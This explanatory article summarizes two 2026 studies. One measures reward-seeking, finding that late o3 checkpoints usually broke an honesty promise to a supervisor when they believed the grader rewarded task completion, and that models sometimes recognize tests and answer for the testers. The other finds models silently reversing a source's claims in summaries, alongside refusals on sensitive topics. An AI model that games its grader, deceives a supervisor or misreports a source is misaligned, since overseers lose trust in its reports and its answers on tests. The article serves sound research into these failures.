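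*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. For the first copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. For the second, they described the reverse. If the model follows its developers, the first copy should be more honest than the second. If it follows the grader, the first copy should be less honest.

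Describing only the grader's preferences could have made a model that was trying to please its users look as if it were trying to please the grader. In early trials, models that read about one party's preference often inferred that other parties shared it. Putting the preferences in the prompt could also fail, because models sometimes recognized the test and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

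The researchers tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to two saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. In the test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

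| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint was usually honest if it had learned that graders reward honesty, and usually dishonest if it had learned the opposite. Its written reasoning often made this choice explicit.

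The same tendency appeared with matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints more often followed the grader over users, leaders and an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This suggests that training specifically increased attention to the grader rather than general obedience.

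Both sets of documents reduced broken promises in the early checkpoint to well below their original rate, probably because the documents discussed honesty so much. This complicates the comparison between the early and late checkpoints. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release, and the tests mostly covered programming. Højmark and colleagues don't claim that released models behave the same way on factual questions.

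If a model learns this habit, better graders will improve its answers only while it believes they are grading. The habit also makes honesty tests less informative, because a model that recognizes a test can give the answer that scores well.

### Correcting a source without saying so

Rewarding true statements can also lead a model to misreport what someone else wrote. If a document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful summary has to attribute that claim to the document. A model that writes "Canberra" instead has named the correct capital but misreported the document.

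Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents written in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models normally accept in one and contradicted it in the other. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families for summaries. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note disagreeing with it.

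Every model summarized the documents it agreed with more faithfully. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was larger in bigger models, at 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On subjective topics, where models presumably had no firm answer, nearly all summaries were faithful.

The gap grew most when developers trained models on preferences. For the largest Tulu-3 model, it was 4.2 points after training on example responses and 31.2 points after direct preference optimization (DPO). Among the model's summaries on health, science and social bias, the share that reversed the source's claim without telling the reader rose from 6% to 47%.

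But a large gap can come from refusals rather than hidden corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on the same sensitive topics it refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and secretly reversed only 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful, though it doesn't mislead anyone about the source.

Hidden reversals also seem to be rare with ordinary writing. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 real posts containing health misinformation and found only two such reversals in 4,592 responses. Between 37% and 46% of the direct summaries were still unfaithful, mostly because the models weakened the source's wording, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims".

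Safety training explains part of the gap. When the researchers repeated post-training on an 8-billion-parameter model without the safety examples, faithfulness on sensitive topics improved by 7.5 points after DPO. Faithfulness fell slightly on factual and mathematical topics, so the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Most of the gap must therefore have another source, perhaps the model's knowledge of the facts.

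Changing the rewarded behavior helped more. The researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that the preferred responses were faithful summaries of false claims, then repeated DPO, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Prompting models to report the source faithfully had mixed results, and five of 15 models did worse with the instruction. Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness on socially sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points. Without the instruction, it had often reported the claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, but the instruction barred it from adding its own knowledge or opinions.
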